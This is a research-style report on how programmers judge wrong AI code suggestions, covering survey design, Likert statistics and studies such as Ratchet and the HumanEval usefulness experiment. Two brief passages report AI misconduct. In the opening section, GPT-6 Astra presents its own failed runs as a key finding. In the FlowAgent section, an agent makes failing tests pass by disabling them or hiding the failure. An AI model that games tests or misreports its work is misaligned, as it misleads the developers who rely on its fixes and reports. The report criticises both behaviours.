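# How programmers judge incorrect AI code suggestions: useful, confusing or harmful

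## Wrong code suggestions and how programmers are asked about them

A suggestion is code that a language model proposes to a programmer, who can accept, change or discard it. A suggestion is wrong if the code does not run or gives the wrong result. A wrong suggestion can still help the programmer, for instance by changing the line that needs fixing, but it can also waste hours of their time. To find out how often each happens, researchers show programmers wrong code and record what they think and do.

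Much of the research on generated code has not included studies with programmers. Automated program repair, for example, uses software to generate patches, which are changes intended to fix a bug. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 260 publications on the subject and found only 17 that included a study with human participants, one of which relied on a single developer. Of the 186 papers that introduced a new tool or technique, 34% claimed that it would help developers but offered no human study in support.

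Leading models now finish software tasks that take people many hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But they still make mistakes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the models in its own experiment so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding.

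### The forms a suggestion takes

The smallest suggestion is a completion, a few words or lines that appear at the cursor while the programmer types. An edit changes existing lines, and a patch is an edit meant to fix a bug. A translation rewrites a program in another programming language. A chat answer usually mixes code with explanation. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own, may propose changes to dozens of files at once. Larger suggestions take more effort to check. A programmer reads a one-line completion in a second or two, while a large change from an agent needs a proper review by someone who did not watch it being written.

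What the programmer wanted also matters. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) surveys 88 papers on people who program with language models, and distinguishes requests for a solution from requests for understanding, such as how a piece of code works or what ways there are to approach a task. In some studies, novices kept exploring this way for all the time they had. A wrong answer to an exploratory question may contain no faulty code but still give the programmer a false belief that causes a fault later. The evidence is also uneven across the forms. Etsenake and Nagappan put two of the 88 papers under translation and six under security.

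### One bug and four fixes

Suppose that a shop delivers free of charge when an order comes to 50 euros or more. A function in its software receives the total and returns True if delivery is free. It contains this line:

`return total > 50`

The line has a bug, because a customer who spends exactly 50 euros has to pay for delivery. The developer who repaired it wrote `return total >= 50`. This is the reference solution, the code that researchers treat as correct in a study. The project also has three unit tests, small programs that each compare the function's output for a given input with the expected value. The expected values are False for an order of 20 euros and True for orders of 50 and 80. The buggy line fails the test for 50.

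A model now proposes four fixes.

| Fix | Proposed line | Unit tests passed | Identical to the reference | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `return 50 <= total` | 3 of 3 | no | correct |
| B | `return total == 50` | 2 of 3 | no | wrong |
| C | `return total > 49` | 3 of 3 | no | wrong |
| D | `return total * 0.9` | 0 of 3 | no | wrong |

Fix A is correct; it is the reference condition with its two sides swapped. Fix B changes the right symbol and adds the missing equals sign but removes the "greater than", so only orders of exactly 50 euros get free delivery. Fix C passes every test because the tests use round amounts, but it also gives free delivery to an order of 49.50. A wrong suggestion that looks right in this way is called a deceptive suggestion. Fix D takes ten per cent off the price, which is unrelated to delivery.

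### Three meanings of "incorrect"

Most large evaluations call a suggestion incorrect when it fails at least one unit test. A computer can run these tests on thousands of suggestions overnight, but they only check the cases somebody thought of. Here, fix C ends up in the same class as fix A.

Comparison with the reference solution is stricter. In *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches using Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Hata and colleagues counted a generated statement as correct only if it was identical to the human developer's. They sorted the rest into statements that differed only in their arguments (the values passed to a method), statements that differed elsewhere, and cases with no usable output. By this rule, fix A and fix D are equally incorrect. A programmer in their survey on wrong fixes described one proposal as potentially better than the original, so the problem is not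 limited to invented examples.

An expert who reads the code can accept fix A and catch fix C, but expert reading is slow, and experts judge more than the code's output. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), maintainers of software projects rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. A maintainer might well reject fix A because the variable comes first everywhere else in the project.

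How a study defines "incorrect" affects any claim that programmers find incorrect code useful. If it compares suggestions with a reference solution, its "incorrect" group may include good code, which would raise the ratings. If it uses unit tests, everything in the "incorrect" group has failed a test, but it counts deceptive suggestions, which pass the tests despite being wrong, as "correct". The study then doesn't examine programmers' reactions to them as reactions to mistakes.

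### Likert items

Researchers often collect programmers' opinions about suggestions with Likert items, which Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. A Likert item is a statement with an ordered set of answers, for example "This fix helps me understand what has to change", answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Four Years in Review*, a critique of how human-robot interaction researchers use the method, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) distinguish a single item from a Likert scale, which is a set of related items whose scores are added up. A single answer carries a good deal of error, but errors tend to average out over several items, so they recommend at least four items for an attitude with many sides, such as trust. Each item should express one idea in plain words.

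Researchers often pair positive statements with negative ones because people tend to agree with whatever they read, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Schrum and colleagues cite an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question and 60% agreed with the negatively worded version. If a survey contains only the statement that fix B is helpful, the researcher cannot tell whether participants agree because they find the fix helpful or because they are being polite.

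Negative items have problems too. Some readers misread them, and a negative statement is often not the exact opposite of the positive one, so reversing its score and adding it to the rest can distort the total. Schrum and colleagues found the literature so divided that they made no recommendation. For code suggestions, the lack of an exact opposite matters less if the researcher reports each item separately. Fix B can both help and confuse the same programmer, so there is no reason to combine the two answers into one number.

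Answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Going from "disagree" to "neutral" may be a small step for most people, and going from "agree" to "strongly agree" a large one. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the numbers are only labels, and that 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would work as well as 1 to 5. Changing the labels can change which average is higher. Suppose two programmers rate how helpful two fixes are. Both give fix B a 3, while fix C gets a 1 and a 4. With the usual labels, fix B has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. With the other labels, the same answers give fix C the higher average, 8.5 to 7.

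Methods based on averages are still common. In a sample of 94 papers from CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 uses of analysis of variance and 84 of t-tests on ordered answers. They found ten uses of the cumulative link models they recommend instead.

The simplest alternative to an average is the share of agreement, which is the number of positive answers divided by the number of all answers. If 12 of 20 programmers choose "agree" or "strongly agree", the share is 60%. In its survey of software developers, *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) counted those two answers as positive, the two kinds of disagreement as negative, and "I don't know" as neutral. The share requires no assumption about the distances between answers, but it doesn't show how strongly people agreed or what the others thought. If 25% agree that a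 fix is harmful, the remaining 75% may have disagreed or had no opinion.

Cumulative link models keep more of the information. They assume a hidden opinion that varies continuously, and a set of thresholds that cut its range into the answers on the form, an idea that *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* sets out in general terms. In one common version,

P(answer ≤ k) = F(tₖ − x)

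where x is the typical opinion of the fix, tₖ is the threshold between answer k and the next one up, and F is a cumulative probability curve such as the normal. The thresholds come from the data, so the steps can be as uneven as people make them.

A further complication is that most studies collect several ratings from each person. A generous programmer marks all four fixes high and a severe one marks them all low, which means that a fifth rating from the same person adds less than a first rating from somebody new. Suppose that 20 programmers rate five fixes each. For the overall share of agreement, a standard formula from survey statistics puts the number of independent ratings that this is worth at

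N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

with N the number of ratings, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between two ratings by one person. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 ratings are worth about 33. A mixed model handles this by giving each rater a term of their own. The linguists who wrote *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies* combined such terms with a cumulative link model for their seven-point ratings. The fixes need similar care. A thousand people who rate the same five fixes still provide evidence about only five fixes.

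### Harmful, confusing or ignorable

A programmer who dislikes a wrong suggestion may find it harmful, confusing or ignorable. A harmful suggestion makes the work worse. For example, if somebody accepts fix C and the tests pass, the shop begins to pay for deliveries that it should charge for. A confusing suggestion wastes time and makes the programmer less certain, even when no wrong code survives. A programmer looking at fix B might wonder whether the offer was always meant for orders of exactly 50 euros, and search the documentation before rejecting it. Fix D is ignorable because a programmer can reject it at a glance, and it wastes little time unless the tool keeps making similar suggestions.

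A fix that is worse on one of these complaints is not always worse on the others. Fix D is the furthest from a solution, but it is probably the safest of the wrong fixes because hardly anybody would accept it. Fix C changes only the number in the buggy line and is the most dangerous. A general question about a suggestion's quality would not show this difference, and a question that combines two complaints may not either. Hata and colleagues used a single statement to ask whether a fix was "harmful or confusing", so we can't tell which of the two a programmer who agreed had in mind.

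Harm is also hard to ask about, because programmers can only report it after they notice the mistake. Anyone who thinks fix C is correct will call it helpful and harmless. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the reference solution next to the suggestion, but participants then know more than programmers do in ordinary work, where no reference solution exists yet.

### Opinions and outcomes

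Likert items about helpfulness measure perceived usefulness, which is how helpful a programmer considers a suggestion. An outcome measure records what happened to the work. For the shop, outcome measures could include whether the programmer repaired the bug, how many minutes it took, and whether an order of 49.50 is now charged for delivery. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. A programmer who accepts fix C finishes quickly and is pleased with the tool, but the code is still wrong. This is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and a satisfaction survey would record it as a success.

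Etsenake and Nagappan divide outcomes into effects on the person, mainly how long a task takes and how much the programmer learns, and effects on the task, such as whether the code is correct and readable. They leave out trust and self-confidence because they want to concentrate on effects that a researcher can assess objectively. A tool might do well on one kind of outcome and badly on the other. For example, students might hand in better programs but understand less of them.

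*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses an outcome measure. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment matters because the more skilled participants might otherwise have picked the newer model. The speed-up alone does not separate the time the slower group lost to wrong suggestions from the time it lost to a lack of good ones.

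## A survey on wrong bug fixes: helpful, confusing or ignorable

In *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches using Neural Machine Translation*, Hata, Shihab and Neubig describe Ratchet, a model that proposes bug fixes in Java, and a survey in which 20 people rated some of its proposals, including wrong ones. Most participants found the wrong fixes helpful. Ratchet is primitive by the standards of 2026, but the researchers asked programmers unusually directly whether wrong fixes were helpful, confusing or ignorable, and any similar survey has to deal with the same weaknesses.

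### Bug fixing as translation

Neural machine translation turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Hata and colleagues treated a line of code before a correction as the original sentence and the same line after the correction as its translation. One of their examples comes from the Camel project, where a developer had corrected a calculation of running time:

`long hours = (long) ((uptime - days) * 60);`

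`long hours = (long) ((uptime - days) * 24);`

They collected such pairs from the histories of five open-source projects and kept only changes in which one line replaced another. This left about 1,500 to 10,000 training pairs per project. Method arguments vary so much that the researchers replaced them with a placeholder and copied the old arguments back in afterwards.

The model has two parts. An encoder reads the old line one token at a time, a token being a word, number or symbol, and condenses it into a list of numbers. A decoder then writes the new line, also token by token. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the old line and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole new line y for an old line x is therefore

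P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) …

An attention mechanism lets the decoder give more weight to particular tokens of the old line, which helps because most of a line usually stays the same. Ratchet doesn't run the code or any tests, and it can't write a word that never appeared in the corrected lines it was trained on.

Hata and colleagues trained a model, Ratchet, on the earlier years of each project and tested it on a later year. For 233 buggy lines, the training data contained every token the model needed. Ratchet reproduced the developer's correction exactly for 141, or 61%. Another 16 proposals differed from the correction only in their arguments, and 21 differed elsewhere. For the remaining 55 lines, Ratchet had no usable proposal or too little confidence in it. On Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, it produced one complete fix, while ELIXIR,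 a repair tool of the time, produced 26. Ratchet is suited to small, repetitive corrections, so survey participants were judging one-line changes, which are about the easiest kind of suggestion to check.

### The questionnaire

Each fix in the survey came with three pieces of code: the buggy version, the developer's actual correction and Ratchet's proposal. Participants marked their agreement with four statements about the proposal on a five-point scale:

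- It helps me understand the required change.
- I could use it as a reference for writing my own fix.
- It is harmful or confusing.
- It does not make sense and I will just ignore it.

The researchers included the two negative statements to learn about the risks of wrong fixes as well as their uses. The last statement combines two claims, since a programmer can understand what a fix does and still ignore it.

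The survey used 15 fixes in three groups of five. The "correct" fixes were identical to the developer's line. The "incorrect" ones differed from it, for example by calling the wrong method or giving the wrong generic type, which in Java states what kind of object a container holds. For the "challenging" fixes, the buggy line or the developer's correction contained a token that was not in the model's training data. Hata and colleagues do not explain how they chose the five fixes in each group.

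The 20 participants, from Canada, the United States and Japan, were 14 graduate students, five undergraduates and a professor. They rated their experience with programming in general and with Java, each from 1 to 5. The researchers classed the six who chose 4 or 5 for both as highly experienced. Self-ratings are a rough measure, and the "low-experience" group of 14 included some people who had been developing software for less than a year and others who had been doing so for more than five.

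### How the participants answered

For the correct fixes, all the experienced participants and most of the others agreed with the two positive statements, and few saw any harm. This is unsurprising, because they saw the same line twice, once as the developer's correction and once as Ratchet's proposal. A few of the less experienced participants did not agree, either because the answers contain some noise or because some people thought that a copy of the correction added nothing to their understanding.

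In both groups, a majority said that the incorrect fixes helped them understand the change and could serve as a reference, and neither group considered them nonsense. Hata and colleagues had expected the fixes to be harmful or confusing because they look so much like the real corrections. Opinions differed more on this question, with 40% of the experienced participants' answers agreeing that a fix was harmful or confusing, compared with 24% of the others' answers.

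Several of the written comments are about taste. One participant would have kept the word `this`, which refers to the current object and is often optional in Java, but called that a personal preference. Another praised a change because "info" seemed clearer than "trace". In Java logging, these words usually set a message's importance, so the change would affect what appears in the log. A third wrote "Changed to a wrong direction." The participant who left the most detailed comment listed what a faulty proposal can still tell a programmer, such as where the fix belongs and which generic type to use, and said this helps somebody who knows the context of the code.

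Most participants reacted negatively to the challenging fixes. In one of them, Ratchet replaced `BigInteger`, a Java class for very large whole numbers, with `toHexString`, which is normally the name of a method that writes a number in base 16. The result does not compile, so it can't run. One participant expected this fix to cause "more confusion than help".

Another challenging fix did better:

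| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Buggy line | `FSDataOutputStream fos = null;` |
| Developer's correction | `HdfsDataOutputStream fos = null;` |
| Ratchet's proposal | `HdfsDataOutputStream copyError = null;` |

The line creates a variable called `fos` for writing data to a file. The developer changed the variable's type to one made for Hadoop's own file system, and Ratchet made the same change. But Ratchet replaced `fos` with an unrelated name because it could not generate a name that never appeared in the corrected lines of its training data. The participants rated this proposal more positively than negatively, although some said it could be confusing.

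If a programmer pasted in the proposal, any later line that used `fos` would stop compiling. The participants apparently did not mind much whether the code would run. The proposal contained the developer's entire change plus one obvious mistake, so a programmer could use the type and ignore the name. The `toHexString` proposal contained nothing a programmer could use. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a wrong fix is more useful when its good and bad parts are easy to tell apart.

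### Whether experience made a difference

The gap between 40% and 24% suggests that experienced programmers are more wary of fixes that are nearly right. Hata and colleagues call this difference a tendency and report no significance test, but their numbers are enough for a rough one. If every participant rated all five incorrect fixes, the six experienced programmers gave 30 answers and the other 14 participants gave 70, so 40% is 12 answers and 24% is about 17.

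Taken together, 29 of the 100 answers agreed that a fix was harmful or confusing. If experience made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two groups would be

√(0.29 × 0.71 × (1/30 + 1/70)) ≈ 0.099

The observed gap is 0.400 − 0.243 = 0.157, or 1.59 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, more often than the usual threshold of one in 20.

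Even this result overstates the evidence, because the test ignores any correlation between answers from the same person. That correlation is unknown. If it were 0.5, the formula for repeated ratings would reduce the 30 answers to the equivalent of 10 independent ones and the 70 to about 23, and the p-value would rise to about 0.36. With a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.24.

One person's answers could also account for the gap. The 12 answers could have come from two people who agreed every time and a third who agreed twice. If one of the first two had disagreed every time instead, the experienced group's share would have been 7 out of 30, or 23%, slightly below the less experienced group's.

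The survey doesn't show that experience is irrelevant, either. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 5 percentage points in one direction to 36 in the other. A study would need about 135 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of the size observed. If each person judged five fixes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, that would take roughly 80 people per group.

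*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study plan, addresses some of these problems. It proposes an experiment in which each freelance developer repairs security flaws both with and without a language model. The power analysis calls for 60 participants, and the analysis of repair times includes a term for each participant. To assess perceived usefulness, the researchers will split the participants into a more experienced and a less experienced half and test whether each half rates the assistant above the neutral midpoint of 3.

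This last step still does not test whether experienced programmers judge suggestions differently. For that, the researchers would have to compare the two halves with each other. Both halves could rate the assistant above 3 but differ widely, or they could give almost the same ratings while one half passes the test and the other narrowly fails it.

### The right answer beside the wrong one

The participants in the Ratchet survey could see the developer's correction while they rated the proposal. This makes sense because Hata and colleagues present the survey as asking whether people notice similarities between generated and actual fixes. Researchers often use the same arrangement to find out whether a patch is correct. For example, in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), 27 undergraduates judged whether 174 patches meant the same as the developers'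 fixes shown next to them. Three students judged each patch, and all three agreed on 88% of the patches.

People can change their minds about a patch even when they can see the answer. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), researchers asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority about a patch to look at it again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five changed their verdict to match the majority's. The researchers contacted only dissenters, so it's unclear how many people in the majority would also have changed their minds.

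Showing the developer's fix on the same screen makes it harder to judge whether a wrong fix is useful. Somebody who understood the required change from the developer's version might credit Ratchet with helping them understand it. Without that version, a programmer would have to work out that the type in `HdfsDataOutputStream copyError = null;` is right and the name is wrong.

Harm is even harder to judge this way. The main danger of a nearly right fix is that somebody accepts it, which is unlikely when the right answer is next to it. *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* describes an experiment in which participants had to do the debugging themselves, and those who received low-quality patches did worse than the control group. Showing the correct fix could also have lowered some of the Ratchet ratings, because a flawed suggestion seems unnecessary beside it. Overall, though,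 it probably made the wrong fixes look more helpful and less harmful than they would be in practice.

Hata and colleagues' explanation for their result has a similar problem. They conclude that imperfect fixes can help because they suggest where a change is needed and what to replace, insert or delete. But Ratchet receives the buggy line as its input, so the location came from the researchers. Highlighting the line without proposing a fix would have told participants just as much about where to look, and the survey did not include that comparison.

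Tools that search for the faulty code themselves are more likely to provide this benefit. Participants in *Program Repair* (2022) commented that repair tools help developers quickly identify suspicious code in an unfamiliar project. However, the tools' reports could also confuse and mislead people.

### Wrong or merely different

Hata and colleagues counted a Ratchet fix as incorrect if it differed from the developer's line, so some "incorrect" fixes may have been good code. The comments about "info" and `this` suggest that some were. One of Ratchet's successful fixes changed `return this.height;` to `return height;`, which normally does the same thing. If the developer had kept `this` and changed something else, they would have had to count that fix as incorrect.

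Some of the original lines may not have contained a bug. The researchers identified bug fixes with SZZ, an algorithm that searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug and the change that repaired it, and they acknowledge that it makes errors. If the developer's "fix" only changed the code's style, a suggestion in a different style is unlikely to do much harm.

A few acceptable fixes could change the result considerably. If two of the five were acceptable and everyone found them helpful, an overall agreement of 55% would require only 25% agreement on the three wrong ones. The apparent majority in favour of wrong code would then mostly reflect approval of good code. The researchers could have avoided this by having an expert sort the fixes into acceptable and wrong ones, and reporting the ratings for each group separately.

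Such sorting is not always easy. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers checked by hand 77 patches that the benchmark had counted as solutions but that behaved differently from the developers' own. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Those patches deal with larger problems than Ratchet's one-line fixes, so the proportions don't carry over. But since researchers often couldn't tell whether a patch was wrong even when it behaved differently, a difference in wording is very weak evidence that a fix is wrong.

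### Similar questions in later studies

No later survey appears to have used the same four statements. The closest is in *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023), where 11 employees, nearly all of them software engineers, reviewed ten suggestions from B-Assist, a tool that posts fixes from code analysis programs as comments on a proposed change. They said whether they would accept each suggestion, modify and accept it, fix the problem their own way, or ignore or reject it, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The option to fix the problem their own way is close to Ratchet's statement about using a proposal as a reference, but it concerns what people would do rather than what they think. There was no question about harm or confusion.

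The answers show that people can find a suggestion useful without wanting to accept it. One of the ten suggestions removed dead code (code that has no effect on the program). Eight of the 11 engineers would rather have fixed this their own way, yet all 11 rated the suggestion 4 or 5 for usefulness. Across all ten suggestions, the engineers chose to ignore or reject the fix in only about 5% of their answers.

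The Bloomberg researchers write that even an incorrect fix can be useful because it draws attention to a problem. That is plausible, but their survey did not test it, because they had not selected the suggestions for being wrong. Four of the ten dealt with formatting and dependencies, and every engineer accepted those unchanged. Unlike the Ratchet survey, this one compared suggested fixes with plain text comments pointing out the problem. When the interviewer asked which they would prefer, the engineers chose the fix in 89% of cases. So they seem to value a suggested fix more than a comment showing where the problem is, at least if most suggestions are good.

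In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 83% of the software professionals surveyed said they use generated code as a reference and modify it, and 36% said they copy and paste it directly. These figures cover generated code in general, so they don't measure how often people learn something from incorrect code.

Some evidence about near misses comes from *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), which describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that proposes a fix when a developer's change causes a test to fail. Developers opened its fixes for 65,069 changes and applied them to 28,554 (44%). The researchers examined some of the cases in which a developer had opened a fix, left it unused and repaired the test by hand. In one, the agent had made a test require more than two messages when the developer wanted exactly three. Ziftci and colleagues think that developers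 in such cases learn from the preview where to make the change, then write it themselves. They infer this from the code, but several developers said in interviews that they had typed in their own version because they wanted a slightly different edit. Unlike Ratchet, FlowAgent had to find where to make the change, so the location did come from the tool.

FlowAgent's worse mistakes included fixes that made a test pass by switching it off or hiding the failure. Several developers said that such suggestions frustrated them, and Ziftci and colleagues consider them a critical problem for users' trust. The Ratchet survey could not have detected such a problem because its participants rated 15 fixes and never had to decide whether to keep using the tool.

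## Code that fails its tests but is rated useful

Hata and colleagues decided whether each fix was incorrect by comparing it with the developer's line. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) used unit tests instead. Professional programmers rated short Python functions from language models, and 213 of these functions had failed their tests. The programmers rated 90 of these 213 (42%) as at least "somewhat useful". They gave the best ratings to the functions they thought were easy to fix.

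### Three questions about each function

The problems came from HumanEval, a collection of 164 small Python exercises. Each has a function header, a comment describing what the function should do, a handwritten solution and a set of unit tests. The tests call the function by the name in the header and check what it returns, so a failure usually means the code is wrong, not just written differently.

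Dibia and colleagues chose 60 of the problems and generated one solution to each problem with each of five models: two sizes of CodeGen and three versions of OpenAI's Codex. All five are weak by the standards of 2026, and 73% of the functions in the final analysis failed their tests.

The participants were software engineers at a large technology company, and 59% of them had never used an AI programming assistant. The researchers excluded three of the 49 participants, who had answered unusually fast and did no better than chance at comparing code. The other 46 judged 12 functions each, which gave 552 sets of ratings for 290 functions, or about two per function. When two people judged the same function, their ratings matched exactly in half the cases and differed by 0.89 points on average. The analysis uses the mean of the two.

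For each problem, participants saw the description, the unit tests and two pieces of code in random order. One was the handwritten reference solution and the other came from a model. They then answered three questions on five-point scales, one at a time, and couldn't go back to change an answer.

Participants first judged whether the two pieces of code do the same thing. Since the reference is correct, anyone who called them completely equivalent must have thought the model's code was correct too. Participants did not yet know which piece was the model's, which kept any prejudice about AI from affecting their answers.

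Participants then saw which was which and answered the second question, how useful the model's code would be to a programmer trying to solve the problem. The researchers described usefulness as the code's value as a starting point. The scale ran from code that participants "would not even want to see" to code they would definitely accept and build on.

The third question was how much effort it would take to turn the model's code into a correct solution similar to the reference. A score of 5 meant no effort.

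### Effort as an explanation

| Test result | Functions | Usefulness of 3 or more | Usefulness below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 77 | 75 | 2 |
| Failed | 213 | 90 | 123 |

Functions that passed their tests almost always got a good rating, but failing was a much weaker sign of a bad one. More than half of the functions rated 3 or higher for usefulness (90 of 165) had failed their tests.

One suggestion was supposed to count the even and odd digits of a number. It could not handle negative numbers, but programmers still found it useful because adding a call to `abs`, which removes the minus sign, would fix it.

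Across all the functions, usefulness correlated more strongly with low effort (0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.95) than with perceived accuracy (0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The intervals do not overlap, and Dibia and colleagues conclude that effort matters at least as much as accuracy.

The explanation is plausible, but a correlation of 0.94 is so high that the two questions probably measured nearly the same thing. One was about the code's value as a starting point, and the next was about how much work remained. Someone who has just rated a function extremely useful is unlikely to then say it needs a lot of fixing. The accuracy question came before the reveal and used a different kind of scale, so its answers were less likely to match the others.

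Nobody in the experiment repaired a function, either, so the effort needed to fix one is a guess. A stronger test would give one group a function with one bug and another group the same function with three bugs, then compare their ratings and repair times.

*Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) summarises an earlier study of GitHub Copilot in which students also liked having a starting point, even an incorrect one. Some accepted wrong suggestions and tried to repair them, while others stopped using the tool.

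### Edit similarity and the combined metric

Researchers who compare models can't ask 46 engineers every time, so they need a score that a computer can calculate. The simplest one in the study is PASS, which is 1 if a function passes its unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. Edit similarity measures how little typing separates the model's code from the reference:

EDIT-SIM = 1 − lev(gen, ref) / max(len(gen), len(ref))

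Here gen is the model's code, ref is the reference and len is the number of characters. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Identical texts have an edit similarity of 1.

A digit counter with the same fault as the one in the study might look like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num):
    even = odd = 0
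    for digit in str(num):
        if int(digit) % 2 == 0:
            even += 1
        else:
            odd += 1
    return even, odd
```

The function turns the number into text and goes through it one character at a time. For 123 it correctly returns 1 and 2. For −12 the first character is a minus sign, which `int` can't convert into a number, so the program stops with an error.

Suppose that the reference is identical except that it has `str(abs(num))` in the third line. Getting there takes five insertions: the four characters of `abs(` and a closing bracket. With spaces and line breaks, the faulty function has 180 characters and the reference has 185, so

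EDIT-SIM = 1 − 5/185 ≈ 0.973

PASS is 0 if any of the tests uses a negative number. Dibia and colleagues propose a combined metric that gives partial credit in such cases:

COMBINED = min(1, PASS + EDIT-SIM) = min(1, 0 + 0.973) = 0.973

A function that passes its tests scores 1 no matter how it is written, because looking more like the reference does not make working code more correct.

The four fixes for the free-delivery bug at the start of this report show where these scores go wrong. The reference code was `return total >= 50`.

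| Fix | Proposed line | Edits | EDIT-SIM | PASS | COMBINED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | `return 50 <= total` | 10 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| B (wrong) | `return total == 50` | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| C (wrong) | `return total > 49` | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| D (wrong) | `return total * 0.9` | 5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

Edit similarity alone ranks the correct fix A last, below a line unrelated to delivery. The combined metric gives fix A the top score because it passes the tests. But it still gives fix D 0.72, mostly for containing `return total`, and gives the deceptive fix C a full score.

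In the experiment, BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts overlapping words and symbols, had the lowest correlation with usefulness, at 0.36. The correlation was 0.48 for EDIT-SIM and either 0.61 or 0.62 for PASS (the paper gives both figures). The combined metric reached 0.70, which the researchers describe as a 14% improvement. Squaring the correlations shows that PASS accounts for about 38% of the variation in usefulness and the combined metric for about 49%.

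Dibia and colleagues were surprised that EDIT-SIM correlated less strongly with effort (0.48) than PASS did (0.62), even though EDIT-SIM counts the changes a programmer would have to make. One possible reason, illustrated by Fix A, is that correct code needs no changes but loses EDIT-SIM points if it looks different from the reference. The number of characters changed is also a poor measure of work, because a programmer can delete a long useless block in a second but might take ten minutes to find the five characters missing from the digit counter.

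The 0.70 needs confirming on new data, because the researchers devised the formula after looking at how usefulness varied with the two scores, then tested it on the same ratings. They call the formula a first attempt. They recommend it for choosing between models, and the separate scores for finding out what a model gets wrong.

### Why 42% is not a base rate

The 42% cannot be read as the chance that a programmer will find a wrong suggestion useful, because of how the experiment was designed, including how its problems were chosen.

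The researchers were most interested in cases where the tests and edit similarity disagree, but for Davinci2, the largest model, the two scores agreed on 70% of the HumanEval problems. To include more of these cases, the researchers sorted the problems into three groups based on Davinci2's answers: code that passed but looked unlike the reference, code that failed but looked similar to it, and code on which the scores agreed. They drew 20 problems from each group, so disagreements made up two thirds of the sample.

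This puts many near misses among the failures. Suppose the agreements and disagreements each split evenly between passes and failures. Davinci2 would then fail 50 of 100 random problems, and 15 of those failures (30%) would look similar to the reference. It would fail 30 of the 60 problems in the study, and 20 of those failures (67%) would look similar.

The sampling almost certainly raised the share of failing code rated useful. For example, if programmers found half of the near misses and a quarter of the other failures useful (both rates are invented), the study would report 42%, but the figure for random problems would be just under a third. The effect was probably smaller for the other four models because the researchers didn't sort the problems by those models' answers.

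The 42% also includes functions with a mean rating of 3, the midpoint of the scale, which meant "somewhat useful". A cut-off of 4 would have given a lower figure. A function also averaged 3 if one person rated it useless and the other gave it the top mark.

Participants could also see the reference solution, which probably raised the ratings, as in the Ratchet survey. With `abs` visible in the code next to it, the digit counter takes seconds to fix. The first question had also made everyone compare the two pieces of code more carefully than most programmers read a completion, and the researchers promised a bonus to the five people who did this best.

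The figure also depends on the kind of mistakes models make. Leading models now solve nearly all exercises like these, and their mistakes occur in larger tasks with code spread over many files. Dibia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such code. They had tried using functions from real projects, but some models reproduced the solutions word for word, and many functions made little sense out of context, even to experts.

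### Tests and reviewers on larger changes

Nobody appears to have repeated the three questions with newer models. The closest evidence on larger changes comes from METR (2026). It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches without telling them where the patches came from. AI agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of SWE-bench, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

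Maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests, and the share was still about half after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. (They accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had in fact merged.) In the Microsoft experiment, 97% of the functions that passed were rated at least somewhat useful. These results are compatible, because a patch can be a good starting point without being ready to merge. But they show that passing tests predicts approval much less well when the code has to fit into an existing project.

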